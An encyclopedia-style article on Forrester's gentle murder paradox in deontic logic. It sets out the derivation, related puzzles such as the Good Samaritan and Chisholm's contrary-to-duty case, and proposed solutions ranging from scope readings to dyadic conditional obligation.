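# Forrester's gentle murder paradox in deontic logic

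## The argument and the older puzzles behind it

The gentle murder paradox is an argument in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher James William Forrester published it in 1984 in a five-page article, "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan". It starts from two rules that most legal codes would contain or imply. The first is that Smith must not murder Jones. The second is that if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently, since a violent murder is worse. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. By the second rule, he ought to murder Jones gently. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so it seems to follow that Smith ought to murder Jones, which conflicts with the first rule.

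Hardly anyone wants to accept that conclusion or give up either rule. The principles of inference that lead from the rules to the conclusion are therefore suspect, and most of them belong to the textbook logic of obligation.

### The textbook logic

Deontic logic became a distinct field after Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, which led to the system now called standard deontic logic, or SDL. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. For any sentence p, O p means "it is obligatory that p", and p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory. Conditionals in SDL are material, which means that p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. The conditional is therefore true whenever p is false, and this causes much of the trouble described below.

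The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the truth conditions of O using possible worlds. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those where everything obligatory in the given world happens. O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world. There must always be at least one acceptable world. The system allows for wrongdoing because the actual world need not be acceptable, so O p can be true while p is false.

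Besides propositional logic, SDL needs only three principles:

- **Distribution:** O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory, and its first part is obligatory too, then so is its second part.
- **The no-conflict principle:** O p → not-O(not-p). Nothing is obligatory together with its own negation.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is O p.

The no-conflict principle holds because there is always at least one acceptable world. If p and not-p were both obligatory, both would be true in that world, which is impossible.

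Forrester's argument depends on the closure rule: if p entails q, then O p entails O q. This rule follows from the other two principles. If p → q is a theorem, then O(p → q) is also a theorem by necessitation, and distribution yields O p → O q. The rule is even plainer in terms of worlds. If p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and q holds wherever p does, then q holds in all of them. Most everyday instances look harmless; for example, someone who ought to buy bread and milk ought to buy milk.

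### Forrester's derivation

Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, reconstructs the argument line by line. It begins with two assumptions about the law:

- **A1:** every kind of murder is forbidden.
- **A2:** it is worse to murder someone violently than to murder someone gently.

Forrester then uses three principles of deontic logic:

- **D1:** O(p → q) → (p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is in fact true, then its second part is obligatory.
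- **D2:** the closure rule.
- **D3:** the no-conflict principle.

Let k stand for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently". The derivation runs as follows.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(not-k) | A1 |
| 2 | O(k → g) | A2 |
| 3 | k → O g | line 2, by D1 |
| 4 | k | assumed as a fact |
| 5 | O g | lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens |
| 6 | g → k | the meaning of "gently" |
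| 7 | O k | lines 5 and 6, by D2 |
| 8 | O k and not-O k | line 7, with line 1 and D3 |

Modus ponens is the step from "if p then q" and p to q. Line 6 relies on the principle that whoever does a thing in a certain manner does the thing. Robinson (1986) calls this adverbial detachment in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*. The last line follows by D3 from the duty not to murder. It states that there is no duty to murder, which contradicts line 7.

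Line 2 does not follow from A2 by logic alone, because A2 ranks two kinds of murder without imposing a duty. Joaquin fills the gap by adding that if murder is unavoidable, it had better be gentle. Robinson avoids the gap by imagining a system of laws from which both rules follow immediately. Robinson's approach seems better, because a legislature that enacted both rules would be enough to create the puzzle, without any theory of how duties arise from comparisons.

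The other line is the third. Joaquin lists D1 as a standard principle of deontic logic, but it is not a theorem of SDL. It fails in a world where Smith murders Jones violently and no murder happens in any of the worlds acceptable from that world's standpoint. In all of those acceptable worlds k is false, so k → g is true, and so is O(k → g). But g is false in all of them, so O g is false.

Adding D1 to SDL would make everything obligatory whenever any obligation is violated, which is much more than Forrester's argument requires. If O(not-k) is true, the closure rule gives O(k → q) for any q, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. If Smith murders Jones, D1 then makes every q obligatory, including the murder, which contradicts O(not-k). This contradiction doesn't depend on the rule about gentleness, and a broken promise or an unpaid fine would also produce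 one.

A shorter version, now common in the literature, avoids the difficulty. McNamara, in *Deontic Logic*, tells it about a man who kills his mother for an inheritance. With Smith and Jones back in their places, its premises are:

1. O(not-k): it is obligatory that Smith does not murder Jones.
2. k → O g: if Smith murders Jones, it is obligatory that he does so gently.
3. k: Smith murders Jones.
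4. g entails k.

The operator now stands inside the second premise, in front of g alone, so D1 is not needed. Modus ponens on the second and third premises gives O g. The closure rule and the fourth premise then give O k. By the no-conflict principle, O k is inconsistent with the first premise, O(not-k). Apart from the premises, the derivation uses only SDL, and it now needs the rule about gentleness to obtain O g.

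McNamara points out that O k is bad enough by itself, even without a contradiction. A logic that allowed conflicts of duty would avoid the contradiction, but it would still imply that a murderer has a duty to murder. Philosophers have disputed each step leading to that conclusion.

### The Good Samaritan

Forrester's title alludes to a puzzle that Arthur Prior published in 1958. Thieves have robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help him. "Jones helps Smith, whom thieves have robbed" appears to be the conjunction of "Jones helps Smith" and "thieves have robbed Smith". If this conjunction is obligatory, the closure rule makes each half of it obligatory, so there ought to have been a robbery. Prior himself put the point in terms of prohibition. If p entails q and q is forbidden, then p is forbidden too. Robbery is forbidden, and helping a robbery victim entails that there was a robbery, so the Samaritan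 must not help.

Other philosophers soon found versions involving only one person. A robber who makes amends has committed a robbery, so by Prior's reasoning the robber is forbidden to make amends. Philosophers used this version against early solutions that relied on the wrongdoer and the helper being different people.

In *"Because" and Good Samaritans*, Tomberlin and McGuinness set out in detail a simple reply that resolves most of these cases. The sentence "Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a robbery" is ambiguous. On one reading, the "ought" covers the whole conjunction, O(h and r), which is false because there ought not to have been a robbery. On the other reading, the "ought" covers only the help, giving (O h) and r. This is true, but the robbery is now a plain fact outside the operator, so the closure rule does not apply to it. This is called the scope reply because logicians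 call the part of a sentence that an operator governs its scope.

Tomberlin and McGuinness then looked for a case that would resist it. In theirs, a thief has stabbed Sue and only Mary is there to help. They suggest it ought to be that *because* Sue has a stab wound and only Mary is available, Mary helps Sue. A "because" statement entails both its parts, so the closure rule again makes the stabbing obligatory, and this time there is no relative clause to move. They conjectured that the scope reply works here as well, since "because p, q" amounts to p, q, and a link of reason or cause between them, and p can be taken outside the "ought" like any other conjunct. They added that if their analysis of "because" was mistaken, the puzzle might remain unsolved.

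Lennart Åqvist's 1967 version is harder to resolve. A bank guard ought to know that a robbery is going on in the bank. Only what is true can be known, so the guard's knowing this entails that there is a robbery. By the closure rule, there ought to be a robbery. Because the robbery is what the guard is supposed to know, it can't be removed from the sentence the way a separate conjunct could. Forrester presented his own case as "the most powerful version yet put forward" of Åqvist's puzzle, as quoted in *Forrester's Paradox* (1986), a reply to his article in the journal *Dialogue*.

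### Chisholm's four sentences

The Good Samaritan puzzles are about entailment. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm raised a different difficulty, about contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone violates another obligation, called the primary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday examples that you should apologise if you have hurt your friend and must pay a fine if you return library books late. In the first example, the primary obligation is not to hurt your friend. Law and morality need such second-best rules to cover apology, compensation, punishment and repair. Forrester's rule about gentle murder is also a contrary-to-duty obligation.

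Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones, who has neighbours in need of help:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

There is nothing strange in this story. The four sentences can all be true together, and none of them follows from the rest. A good translation into SDL should preserve both features, and none does. With a for "Jones goes to their aid" and t for "Jones tells them", these are the candidates:

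| Sentence | First rendering | Second rendering | Third rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O a | O a | O a |
| 2 | O(a → t) | O(a → t) | a → O t |
| 3 | not-a → O(not-t) | O(not-a → not-t) | not-a → O(not-t) |
| 4 | not-a | not-a | not-a |
| Result | contradiction | sentence 3 follows from 1 | sentence 2 follows from 4 |

The first rendering stays closest to the English. But O a and O(a → t) give O t by distribution, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours. Modus ponens on the last two lines gives O(not-t), so he ought not to tell them. The no-conflict principle rules out both obligations holding together.

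The second rendering puts the operator in front of both conditionals. Since a conditional with a false first part is true, a entails not-a → not-t, and the third line follows from the first by the closure rule. Jones's duty to go would by itself imply both the rule that he keep quiet if he stays at home and the opposite rule, O(not-a → t), so the translation doesn't capture the meaning of Chisholm's third sentence. The second line of Forrester's longer derivation has the same defect, because O(k → g) follows from O(not-k) whether or not the law requires gentleness.

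The third rendering puts the operator inside both conditionals, which makes the second sentence redundant. Jones does not go, so a is false and a → O t is trivially true. The remaining combination puts the operator inside the second sentence and in front of the third, and it has both redundancies.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts that Chisholm was right and that no combination of O with a material conditional can express his third sentence. Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* recalls that many concluded that deontic logic needs a special two-place operator for conditional obligation.

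### What Forrester's case adds

In Chisholm's story, the contrary-to-duty obligation is an obligation to keep quiet. Jones can keep quiet whether he goes or not, so the closure rule cannot derive a duty to stay at home from the duty to keep quiet. The contradiction is between a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. Smith's position is worse, because he can satisfy the second rule, which requires a gentle murder, only by violating the first, which forbids murder. Since murdering gently entails murdering, the closure rule derives a duty to murder as soon as the second rule applies.

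The Good Samaritan cases also have a wrong inside a required act, but there the wrong is already in place when the helper acts. Even the repentant robber performs two acts, first the robbery and then the amends, whereas Smith performs only one. This also makes the scope reply hard to apply. One can try to split "Smith murders Jones gently" into the fact that Smith murders Jones and the duty to do it gently. But "he does it gently" is not a complete sentence on its own, since "it" still refers to the murder, and someone who wants the murder outside the "ought" has to explain what is left inside. Forrester maintained that his version blocks the scope solution. Joaquin traces this to the adverb and to D1, which takes the argument from the reading where "ought" governs the whole conditional to the one where it governs only the second half.

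Because the puzzle depends on a contrary-to-duty rule, McNamara groups it with Chisholm's puzzle rather than Prior's, and notes that many expect a solution to either to solve the other. But it may not. A logic could drop necessitation, and with it the closure rule, but keep distribution. It could then no longer derive O k from O g, so it would avoid the duty to murder. The first rendering of Chisholm's puzzle would still be contradictory in this logic, since that contradiction needs only distribution, modus ponens and the no-conflict principle.

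Hector-Neri Castañeda, who had been working on the Good Samaritan since the 1960s, called Forrester's argument "the deepest paradox of deontic logic" in a 1985 talk. By Joaquin's account, Castañeda had persuaded Forrester that the closure rule was the likely source of the problem. Forrester wrote that if the rule had to go, standard deontic logic "must be in a bad way". The two-line proof derives the rule from distribution and necessitation in SDL, so anyone who gives up the rule must also give up one of those.

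## Answers that reject a step of the argument

Forrester blamed the closure rule, but a critic can reject an earlier step in his longer derivation, the one that uses D1 to infer O g from O(k → g) and k. The counterexample to D1 needs only two worlds: the actual one, where Smith murders Jones violently, and the only acceptable one, where there are no murders.

| | Actual world | Acceptable world |
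|---|---|---|
| k | true | false |
| g | false | false |
| k → g | false | true |
| k → not-g | true | true |

Forrester's premises are all true in the actual world and O g, the claim that Smith ought to murder gently, is false, so there is no contradiction. The simplest answer to Forrester is therefore to accept the rule in this form and deny that it gives Smith this duty.

On this reading, a rule about gentleness adds nothing to a ban on murder, because O(k → g) follows from the ban alone. As the last row of the table shows, k → not-g is also true in the acceptable world, so O(k → not-g), which requires any murder to be violent, follows from the ban too. The two rules together are equivalent to the ban, because the only way to satisfy both conditionals is not to murder. Counting violations does not separate gentle murder from violent murder either, because a violent murderer breaks k →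 g and a gentle one breaks k → not-g, which is just as obligatory.

The alternative is to read the rule as k → O g, as the shorter version of the paradox does. This reading does require gentleness, but it is false in the model, where k is true and O g is not. For it to be true while Smith murders Jones, every acceptable world would have to contain a gentle murder, and then O(not-k) would be false. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, consider this the main problem, because SDL makes the sentences inconsistent although they seem perfectly consistent. McNamara gives a reason to reject k → O g outright, which is that the mere fact that someone is going to commit a horrible and entirely avoidable act should not make a slightly less horrible act obligatory. But a critic who rejects both readings still has to explain what the legislature enacted, and the search for a third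 reading led many logicians to dyadic obligation.

The 1986 exchange in *Dialogue* brought out a second conflict between the two rules. In *Forrester's Paradox*, Jacquette observed that a duty not to murder implies a duty not to murder gently, or kindly, or quickly. Murdering gently entails murdering, so not murdering entails not murdering gently, and the closure rule leads from O(not-k) to O(not-g). The converse does not hold, since a duty not to kill cruelly does not imply a duty not to kill. O(not-g) directly contradicts O g, so once Smith has a duty to murder gently, the two rules conflict even if nobody derives a duty to murder.

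Robinson replied that Jacquette's derivation works only if "whoever murders gently murders" is a theorem and not just a truth about Smith, and added that it is reasonable to treat it as one. The requirement matters because the closure rule concerns the acceptable worlds, where a conditional that only happens to be true in our world may be false. Robinson also quoted Brian Chellas's textbook on modal logic, in which the acceptable worlds together represent a standard of obligation, and O p is true when that standard entails p. In the two-world model, the standard is that there be no murder, which entails k → g and k → not-g but not g.

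### The adverb's scope

Anyone who accepts O g can still ask what the "ought" governs. The scope reply to the Good Samaritan took the robbery outside the operator, but it seemed to fail for Smith because "he does it gently" cannot stand alone as a sentence. Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, addressed this difficulty with Donald Davidson's 1967 analysis of action sentences.

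On Davidson's analysis, sentences about actions are about events. "Smith murders Jones gently" means that there is an event e, that e is a murder of Jones by Smith, and that e is gentle. With M for "is a murder of Jones by Smith" and G for "is gentle", this becomes ∃e(Me and Ge), where ∃e abbreviates "there is an event e such that". The adverb has turned into a conjunct, and the variable e does the work of the troublesome "it". "Smith ought to murder Jones gently" can then mean either of two things:

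- **O∃e(Me and Ge):** it ought to be that there is a gentle murder.
- **∃e(Me and O Ge):** there is a murder, and it ought to be gentle.

Forrester's conclusion follows on the first reading. If every acceptable world contains an event that is both a murder and gentle, then every acceptable world contains a murder, so Smith ought to murder Jones. On the second reading, the murder is a plain fact, and the closure rule can apply only to Ge. An event can be gentle without being a murder, so no duty to murder follows.

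The second reading has its own difficulty if O keeps its SDL truth conditions. For O Ge to be true, the event that is actually Smith's murder of Jones must be gentle in every acceptable world. The acceptable worlds contain no murders, so the event would have to occur in them as something else, perhaps a harmless push. If a murder could not have been anything but a murder, the ban and the duty conflict again, because no world can satisfy both. A defender can deny that "this ought to be gentle" is a claim about what happens to this event in acceptable worlds, but then needs another account of what makes it true.

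Lou Goble objected in a 1991 article, "Murder Most Gentle", that the scope answer does not carry over to variants of the paradox. Willer (2012), in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, considers the objection conclusive. For illustration, suppose a landlord requires that the front door not be red, and that if it is red, it be scarlet. A tenant paints it crimson. Even if the door is placed outside the "ought", so that the duty is about this particular door, the duty is still that it be scarlet. Whatever is scarlet is red, so the closure rule yields a duty that the door be red. There is no conjunct to move outside the "ought", because "scarlet" does not divide into "red" and a second, independent property as "gentle murder" divides into "murder" and "gentle". So even if Davidson's analysis is right about adverbs, it does not solve this puzzle, which has the same structure.

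### The closure rule

Goble rejected the closure rule, as Forrester had suggested. Van der Torre and Tan report that in Goble's logic, O(not-k) is consistent with O g but not with O k. The story seems to require this, since the legislature wants both of its rules and nobody wants a duty to murder.

Giving up the rule means giving up the idea that O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world. One replacement compares worlds in pairs. Blumberg and Hawthorne (2023), in *Inheritance*, describe a family of such theories, including one known as actualism. According to the actualist, p ought to be the case when the closest world where p is true is better than the closest world where it is false. The closest world is the one most like the actual world, and the actual world is always closest to itself. Suppose that Smith in fact murders Jones violently. The theory then gives these results:

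| Sentence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(not-k) | no murder is better than the violent murder | true |
| O g | a gentle murder is better than the violent murder | true |
| O k | the violent murder is not better than no murder | false |
| O(not-g) | the violent murder is not better than a gentle one | false |

An opponent of the closure rule would welcome the first three lines. The fourth is harder to accept, because it implies that Smith ought not to murder Jones but has no duty to refrain from murdering him gently. Willer takes it as uncontroversial that the general ban covers gentle murders, whatever one thinks of the closure rule, and concludes that O(not-k) and O g still conflict without the rule.

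Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, make the point with a less contentious method of killing. Someone ordered not to kill must surely be able to infer that killing by strangling is wrong. This inference applies the closure rule again, since not killing entails not killing by strangling. The actualist cannot guarantee it. If Smith shoots Jones, and strangling him would have been equally bad, then the closest world without a strangling is the actual one, and it is no better than the closest world with one. On the actualist view, Smith therefore has no duty not to strangle Jones. Blumberg and Hawthorne raise a similar objection with a menu on which both the chicken and the prawns are poisoned. The actualist view implies that a diner who orders the prawns had no duty to avoid the chicken.

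An actualist can reply that these prohibitions lapse only for people who are already doing something as bad or worse. If Smith leaves Jones alone, the closest world in which he strangles Jones is much worse than the actual one, so he has a duty not to strangle him. But a prohibition that lapses for someone already killing by other means is not much like the law of murder.

Prakken and Sergot want to keep the closure rule "at least in some restricted form", though they acknowledge reasons to doubt it that have nothing to do with Smith. The best known is Ross's paradox, in which the rule implies that if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. Hansen argues that restricting the rule, as Sven Danielsson had proposed, does not solve Ross's paradox or Prior's. To solve Forrester's paradox, a restricted rule has to allow the step from "do not kill" to "do not kill by strangling"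 and block the step from "do not kill" to "do not kill gently", although both are ways of killing. The only obvious difference is that the legislature has gone on to require killing gently.

Blumberg and Hawthorne defend the closure rule with an example that many philosophers have used against it. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best-qualified reviewer, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review, which would be worse than leaving it to someone less qualified. It sounds true that he ought to accept and write, and false that he ought to accept. Accepting and writing entails accepting, so the closure rule appears to fail. Yet "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds like a contradiction, which is hard to explain if both halves are true.

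On this view, "ought" depends on a list of options that can change between sentences. When people ask whether Procrastinate ought to accept, they normally consider only what he can do right away: accept or decline. Declining is the better option of the two. "He ought to accept and write" makes no sense with so coarse a list, so people switch to a finer one, on which accepting and writing is the best option. On the finer list, it is also true that he ought to accept. The closure rule holds as long as the list stays fixed and is fine enough for both sentences.

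As evidence, Blumberg and Hawthorne describe an official who can sign treaties with two neighbouring countries. Signing both would be best, and signing only the first would bring war. The sentence "you ought to sign the first treaty" sounds wrong if the official has to wait until tomorrow to sign the second and may never sign it, but it sounds right if one button signs both at once.

They do not offer this as a complete defence of the closure rule, and they do not discuss Smith. But "Smith has to murder Jones gently, but he doesn't have to murder him" sounds as bad as the sentence about Procrastinate, which counts against Goble's view that O g is true and O k is false. Their theory would also trace the contradiction to a change in the list of options rather than to the closure rule. If Smith's options are a violent murder, a gentle murder and no murder, the last is best, and he has no duty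 to murder gently. If the list contains only the two murders, the gentle one is best, and both O g and O k are true. No single list makes both O g and O(not-k) true, so the contradiction disappears, but anyone who uses the shorter list must accept that, relative to it, Smith ought to murder Jones.

### Acts, commands and times

Another group of answers rejects SDL's starting point, which is to attach O to ordinary descriptive sentences. Castañeda distinguished propositions, which are true or false, from what he called practitions: commands, requests, intentions and other contents that direct someone to act. "Amanda is cleaning her room" expresses a proposition, whereas "Amanda, clean your room" expresses a practition. On his view, a duty to do something attaches to a practition. The circumstances in which the duty applies are propositions, so the logic does not turn them into further duties.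 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, his 1981 article *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* argues that this distinction resolves Chisholm's puzzle and most of the other deontic puzzles.

Castañeda's distinction between circumstances and the content of commands works well for the Good Samaritan, where the robbery is a circumstance and Jones is commanded only to help. Prakken and Sergot object that in Forrester's case the condition and the required behaviour are both acts. Castañeda could answer that the same act can be both a circumstance and the content of a command. But the command would still be "Smith, murder Jones gently", and obeying it involves murdering Jones. To avoid this, he would have to leave only the gentleness inside the command, which is the scope answer again. Willer groups Castañeda's 1985 and 1986 replies to Forrester with Sinnott-Armstrong's.

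Joaquin defends a simpler version without Castañeda's metaphysics. On this version, "ought" must apply to imperatives, because facts cannot have duties and nobody can command a fact. Forrester's premises apply it to descriptions of what Smith does, so Joaquin concludes that the paradox is "simply ill-formulated". Joaquin argues that the closure rule fails for the same reason, since "If Amanda's room is dirty, then Amanda cleans it" does not imply that if the room ought to be dirty, Amanda ought to clean it. However, this is not a counterexample to the SDL closure rule that Forrester needs. That rule applies only to entailments, such as "whoever murders gently murders", and a dirty room does not entail that anyone cleans it.

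Joaquin anticipates an opponent who rewrites the paradox with imperatives throughout. He replies that the step from a duty to murder gently to a duty to murder still relies on a factual premise, "if Smith murders Jones gently, then Smith murders Jones", and that no principle lets us derive duties from facts. But the opponent does not need the factual premise. Joaquin agrees with Castañeda that imperatives can entail one another, as "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". In the same way, "murder Jones gently" seems to entail "murder Jones". If Davidson is right about adverbs, both inferences work by dropping a conjunct. Smith then has a duty to murder by the closure rule for imperatives, without the factual premise.

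In 1987, John-Jules Meyer offered a solution that uses dynamic logic, which was developed for reasoning about what computer programs do. In *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, Meyer recounts that the system starts from Alan Ross Anderson's idea of adding to an ordinary modal logic a special sentence V, which means that a violation has occurred. An action is forbidden if performing it always leads to V, and obligatory if not performing it always leads to V. The logic thus distinguishes actions from the sentences that describe their results.

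These definitions do not by themselves block the closure step. One way of not murdering Jones gently is not to murder him at all. If every way of not murdering gently led to a violation, then not murdering would too, and murder would be obligatory. To avoid this, a dynamic logician can make the secondary duty begin after the first act, as in "after hurting your friend, you must apologise". This solution suits apologies and fines, but it does not suit gentleness, because gentleness is a feature of the murder and not something Smith can do afterwards.

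Solutions that rely on time run into the same obstacle. They work for Chisholm's paradox, in which Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming while he can still go, and ought not to tell them once it is too late. These duties apply at different times, so they don't conflict. But Smith breaks the rule against murder and obeys the rule to murder gently at the same moment. A time-based solution could separate the two rules only if there were an interval when Smith could no longer avoid killing his victim but could still choose how. Some murders have such an interval, but the rule about gentleness also applies to murders in which a single decision settles both whether and how the victim is killed.

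Prakken and Sergot give an example that defeats both kinds of solution. The regulations for a holiday cottage say that there must be no fence, and that if there is a fence, it must be white. These rules apply even if nobody acts, so the distinction between acts and circumstances does not apply. No time passes between breaking the first rule and obeying the second. Since a white fence is a fence, the duty to have a white one implies, by the closure rule, a duty to have a fence, as in the case of Smith's murder.

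Willer nevertheless thinks the temporal solutions were partly right, because what someone ought to do depends on which possibilities remain open, and the passage of time rules some of them out. But people also set possibilities aside when they reason about a supposition, even when nothing in the world has changed. A legislator drafting the rule about gentle murder, perhaps years before Smith has any quarrel with Jones, supposes that there will be a murder.

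## Answers that make obligation conditional

A legislator who supposes that there will be a murder, and asks how the murderer should act, is comparing bad outcomes. SDL cannot express the comparison, because it sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and every world with a murder is unacceptable. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 replaced the two groups with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. They also gave the obligation operator a second argument for the supposition. O(q | p), read "given p, it is obligatory that q", is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p is true, provided that p is possible. An unconditional duty becomes O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology. Since ⊤ is true in every world, O(q | ⊤) is true when q holds in all the best worlds overall, as with O q in SDL.

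### A model with three worlds

Three worlds are enough for Smith and Jones:

| World | k | g | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No murder | false | false | best |
| Gentle murder | true | true | middle |
| Violent murder | true | false | worst |

- **O(not-k | ⊤) is true.** The best world of all contains no murder.
- **O(g | k) is true.** The best world with a murder is the one with the gentle murder.
- **O(k | ⊤) is false.** There is no murder in the best world.

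Both of the legislature's rules hold, even if the violent murder actually happens. The rule about gentleness also adds something to the ban on murder. In SDL, the ban implies that any murder ought to be violent, but here O(not-g | k) is false because the best murder is gentle.

The closure rule remains valid as long as the condition stays the same, so O(g | k) implies O(k | k), which means that if Smith murders Jones, it is obligatory that he murders him. Many critics regard this as a fundamental flaw. Prakken and Sergot reply that the formula means only that the best murder-worlds contain a murder. O(p | p) is true for every possible p, and violating it would require p to be both true and false. They compare it to O ⊤, the equally empty duty in SDL that a tautology be true. The comparison seems fair while the condition stays in place, because O(k | k) would revive the paradox only if the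 condition could be dropped, leaving an unconditional duty to murder.

### When the condition can be dropped

Factual detachment drops the condition by inferring O q from O(q | p) and the fact that p. Van der Torre and Tan point out that this brings the paradox back. Smith murders Jones, so O(g | k) gives O(g | ⊤), and the closure rule then gives O(k | ⊤), which contradicts the ban. In a Hansson–Lewis logic, where O(p | p) holds for every possible p, factual detachment would even make everything that happens obligatory, so nobody could ever do wrong. The inference fails in the three-world model, since when Smith murders Jones, k and O(g | k) are true but O(g | ⊤) is false.

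Without detachment, however, Smith learns only what he ought to do under certain conditions, never what he ought to do outright. Prakken and Sergot therefore allow detachment when p is settled, meaning that p is true in every world still open. If every open world contains a murder, the best open worlds with a murder are the same as the best open worlds, so the condition makes no difference. Their example is a promise you were supposed to keep yesterday but broke. You kept it in none of the worlds still open, so the duty to apologise becomes unconditional and the duty to keep the promise lapses. Resolving to break a promise does not have this effect, since you could still change your mind.

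The restriction answers McNamara's objection to k → O g, since Smith has no duty to murder gently while he can still avoid the murder. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DeCew made the same point about promises: while I can still keep my promise, I ought to keep it, and even if I will break it, it does not follow that I ought to apologise.

But the restricted rule rarely helps Smith because, as Prakken and Sergot concede, by the time a murder is settled, its manner usually is too. An exception would be if Smith had given Jones a slow poison with no antidote but could still give him a painkiller. Then O g follows, and so does O k, because the murder is now part of every open future. No contradiction arises, since the duty not to murder has lapsed, but Smith now has a duty to murder, which McNamara considered bad enough without a contradiction. Prakken and Sergot see nothing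 odd in calling something obligatory when nobody can any longer bring it about or prevent it, but this is quite different from how the word is used in law.

Hansson–Lewis logics do allow deontic detachment, the inference from O(q | p) and O p to O q. If all the best worlds are p-worlds, they are also the best p-worlds, so q holds in them. A logic with the no-conflict principle cannot allow both deontic and factual detachment without restriction, as Chisholm's story shows. Deontic detachment gives Jones a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming, and factual detachment gives him a duty not to tell them.

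Philosophers disagree about whether to keep factual or deontic detachment. Mott and Niles favour reading contrary-to-duty rules as counterfactuals, such as "if Jones were not to go, it would be obligatory that he not tell them". On this reading, factual detachment holds without restriction and Chisholm's sentences are consistent. The gentle murder is harder, because the counterfactual rule and the fact that Smith murders together give him a duty to murder gently, from which the closure rule again derives a duty to murder. Bonevac treats the rules as defaults, which hold in normal cases, and lets factual detachment override deontic detachment when they conflict. This doesn't settle Smith's case either, because the duty to murder gently (O g) conflicts with the ban on murder, which is a premise and not derived by deontic detachment. Greenspan and DeCew hold that an obligation can be detached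 from a conditional only once the condition is settled.

Prakken and Sergot also object to letting one rule override another here. Suppose the cottage regulations about white fences also permit fences at cottages by the sea. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has broken no rule, because the permission is an exception to the ban. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but still owes the fine for having a fence. A logic in which the rule about colour overrides the ban would treat the two owners alike.

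### Adding to the condition

Refusing factual detachment is not enough to keep a dyadic logic consistent. Van der Torre and Tan derive a contradiction without it, using the closure rule and strengthening the antecedent, which carries a duty over from a condition to a more specific one:

1. O(not-k | ⊤): the ban on murder.
2. O(not-g | ⊤): from line 1 by the closure rule, since not murdering entails not murdering gently.
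3. O(not-g | k): from line 2 by adding k to the condition.
4. O(g | k): the rule about gentleness.
5. O(g and not-g | k): from lines 3 and 4.

One safeguard is to carry a duty over to a new condition only if it can still be met under that condition. This prevents a direct step from the ban to O(not-k | k), but it does not prevent line 3, because Smith can murder Jones without doing it gently.

In the three-world model, line 2 is true and line 3 is false, so the Hansson–Lewis answer is to reject strengthening the antecedent. But people constantly rely on this inference, as when they infer "do not kill in the morning" from "do not kill". The logic permits a ranking that nobody would defend, with a peaceful afternoon first, a morning murder second and a peaceful morning last. On that ranking, the general ban is true but the ban on morning murders is false.

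Lewis's assumption that any two worlds are comparable partly solves this problem. With it, a duty still holds under any condition that is true in at least one of the best worlds, and it is presumably morning in some of them. Prakken and Sergot consider the assumption too strong, and it does not help when the condition is itself a violation. Smith does not break into Jones's house in any of the best worlds, so the logic does not guarantee that he ought not to murder Jones once he has broken in.

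Van der Torre and Tan keep both rules of inference but fix their order. The premises are phase-one duties, and a reasoner may add to their conditions, subject to the safeguard. The reasoner may then convert the result into a phase-two duty and weaken it with the closure rule, but cannot convert it back. "Do not kill" becomes "do not kill in the morning" in phase one and "do not strangle anyone in the morning" in phase two. The contradiction no longer follows, because k cannot be added to the condition once the closure rule has been applied, as in line 2. The safeguard also blocks adding k first, since Smith cannot both murder and not murder.

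This order is justified because it must be possible to fulfil a derived duty together with each duty it came from. Smith could fulfil the duty in line 3 only by murdering Jones in a way that isn't gentle, which would break the ban that the duty was derived from. For one version of their logic, van der Torre and Tan report a proof that any derivation that passes this test at every step can be rearranged into the two phases, so the fixed order loses no conclusion that the test allows.

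The phases also correspond to two ways of using a ranking of worlds. A phase-two duty depends only on the best worlds. A phase-one duty is stricter, requiring that among the worlds satisfying its condition, every world that meets the duty ranks above every world that breaks it. In the three-world model, "Do not murder" meets this requirement, but "Do not murder gently" fails because the violent murderer obeys it in a world that ranks below the one where the gentle murderer breaks it.

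One drawback is that the wording of the rules matters. Suppose a legislature bans murder and theft in two separate rules. The ban on murder then still applies to thieves. If it instead enacts "do not murder and do not steal" as a single rule, the safeguard stops anyone from adding theft to the condition. Splitting the rule first doesn't help, because that ends phase one, and theft can't be added afterwards. The second statute, unlike the first, therefore implies no ban on murder for people who steal, which would surprise most lawyers.

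### Conditions as contexts

Prakken and Sergot read k in O(g | k) as a context, a set of circumstances that someone takes as given when deciding what to do. On this reading, O(g | k) is not an ordinary conditional that takes effect when k comes true. When Smith chooses how to kill Jones, he takes the killing as given. The legislator anticipates this choice of context but does not approve of it, and can forbid everything in it. The ban on murder and the rule about gentleness therefore both apply to Smith without having to be weighed against each other, and a gentle murderer still faces the penalty for murder.

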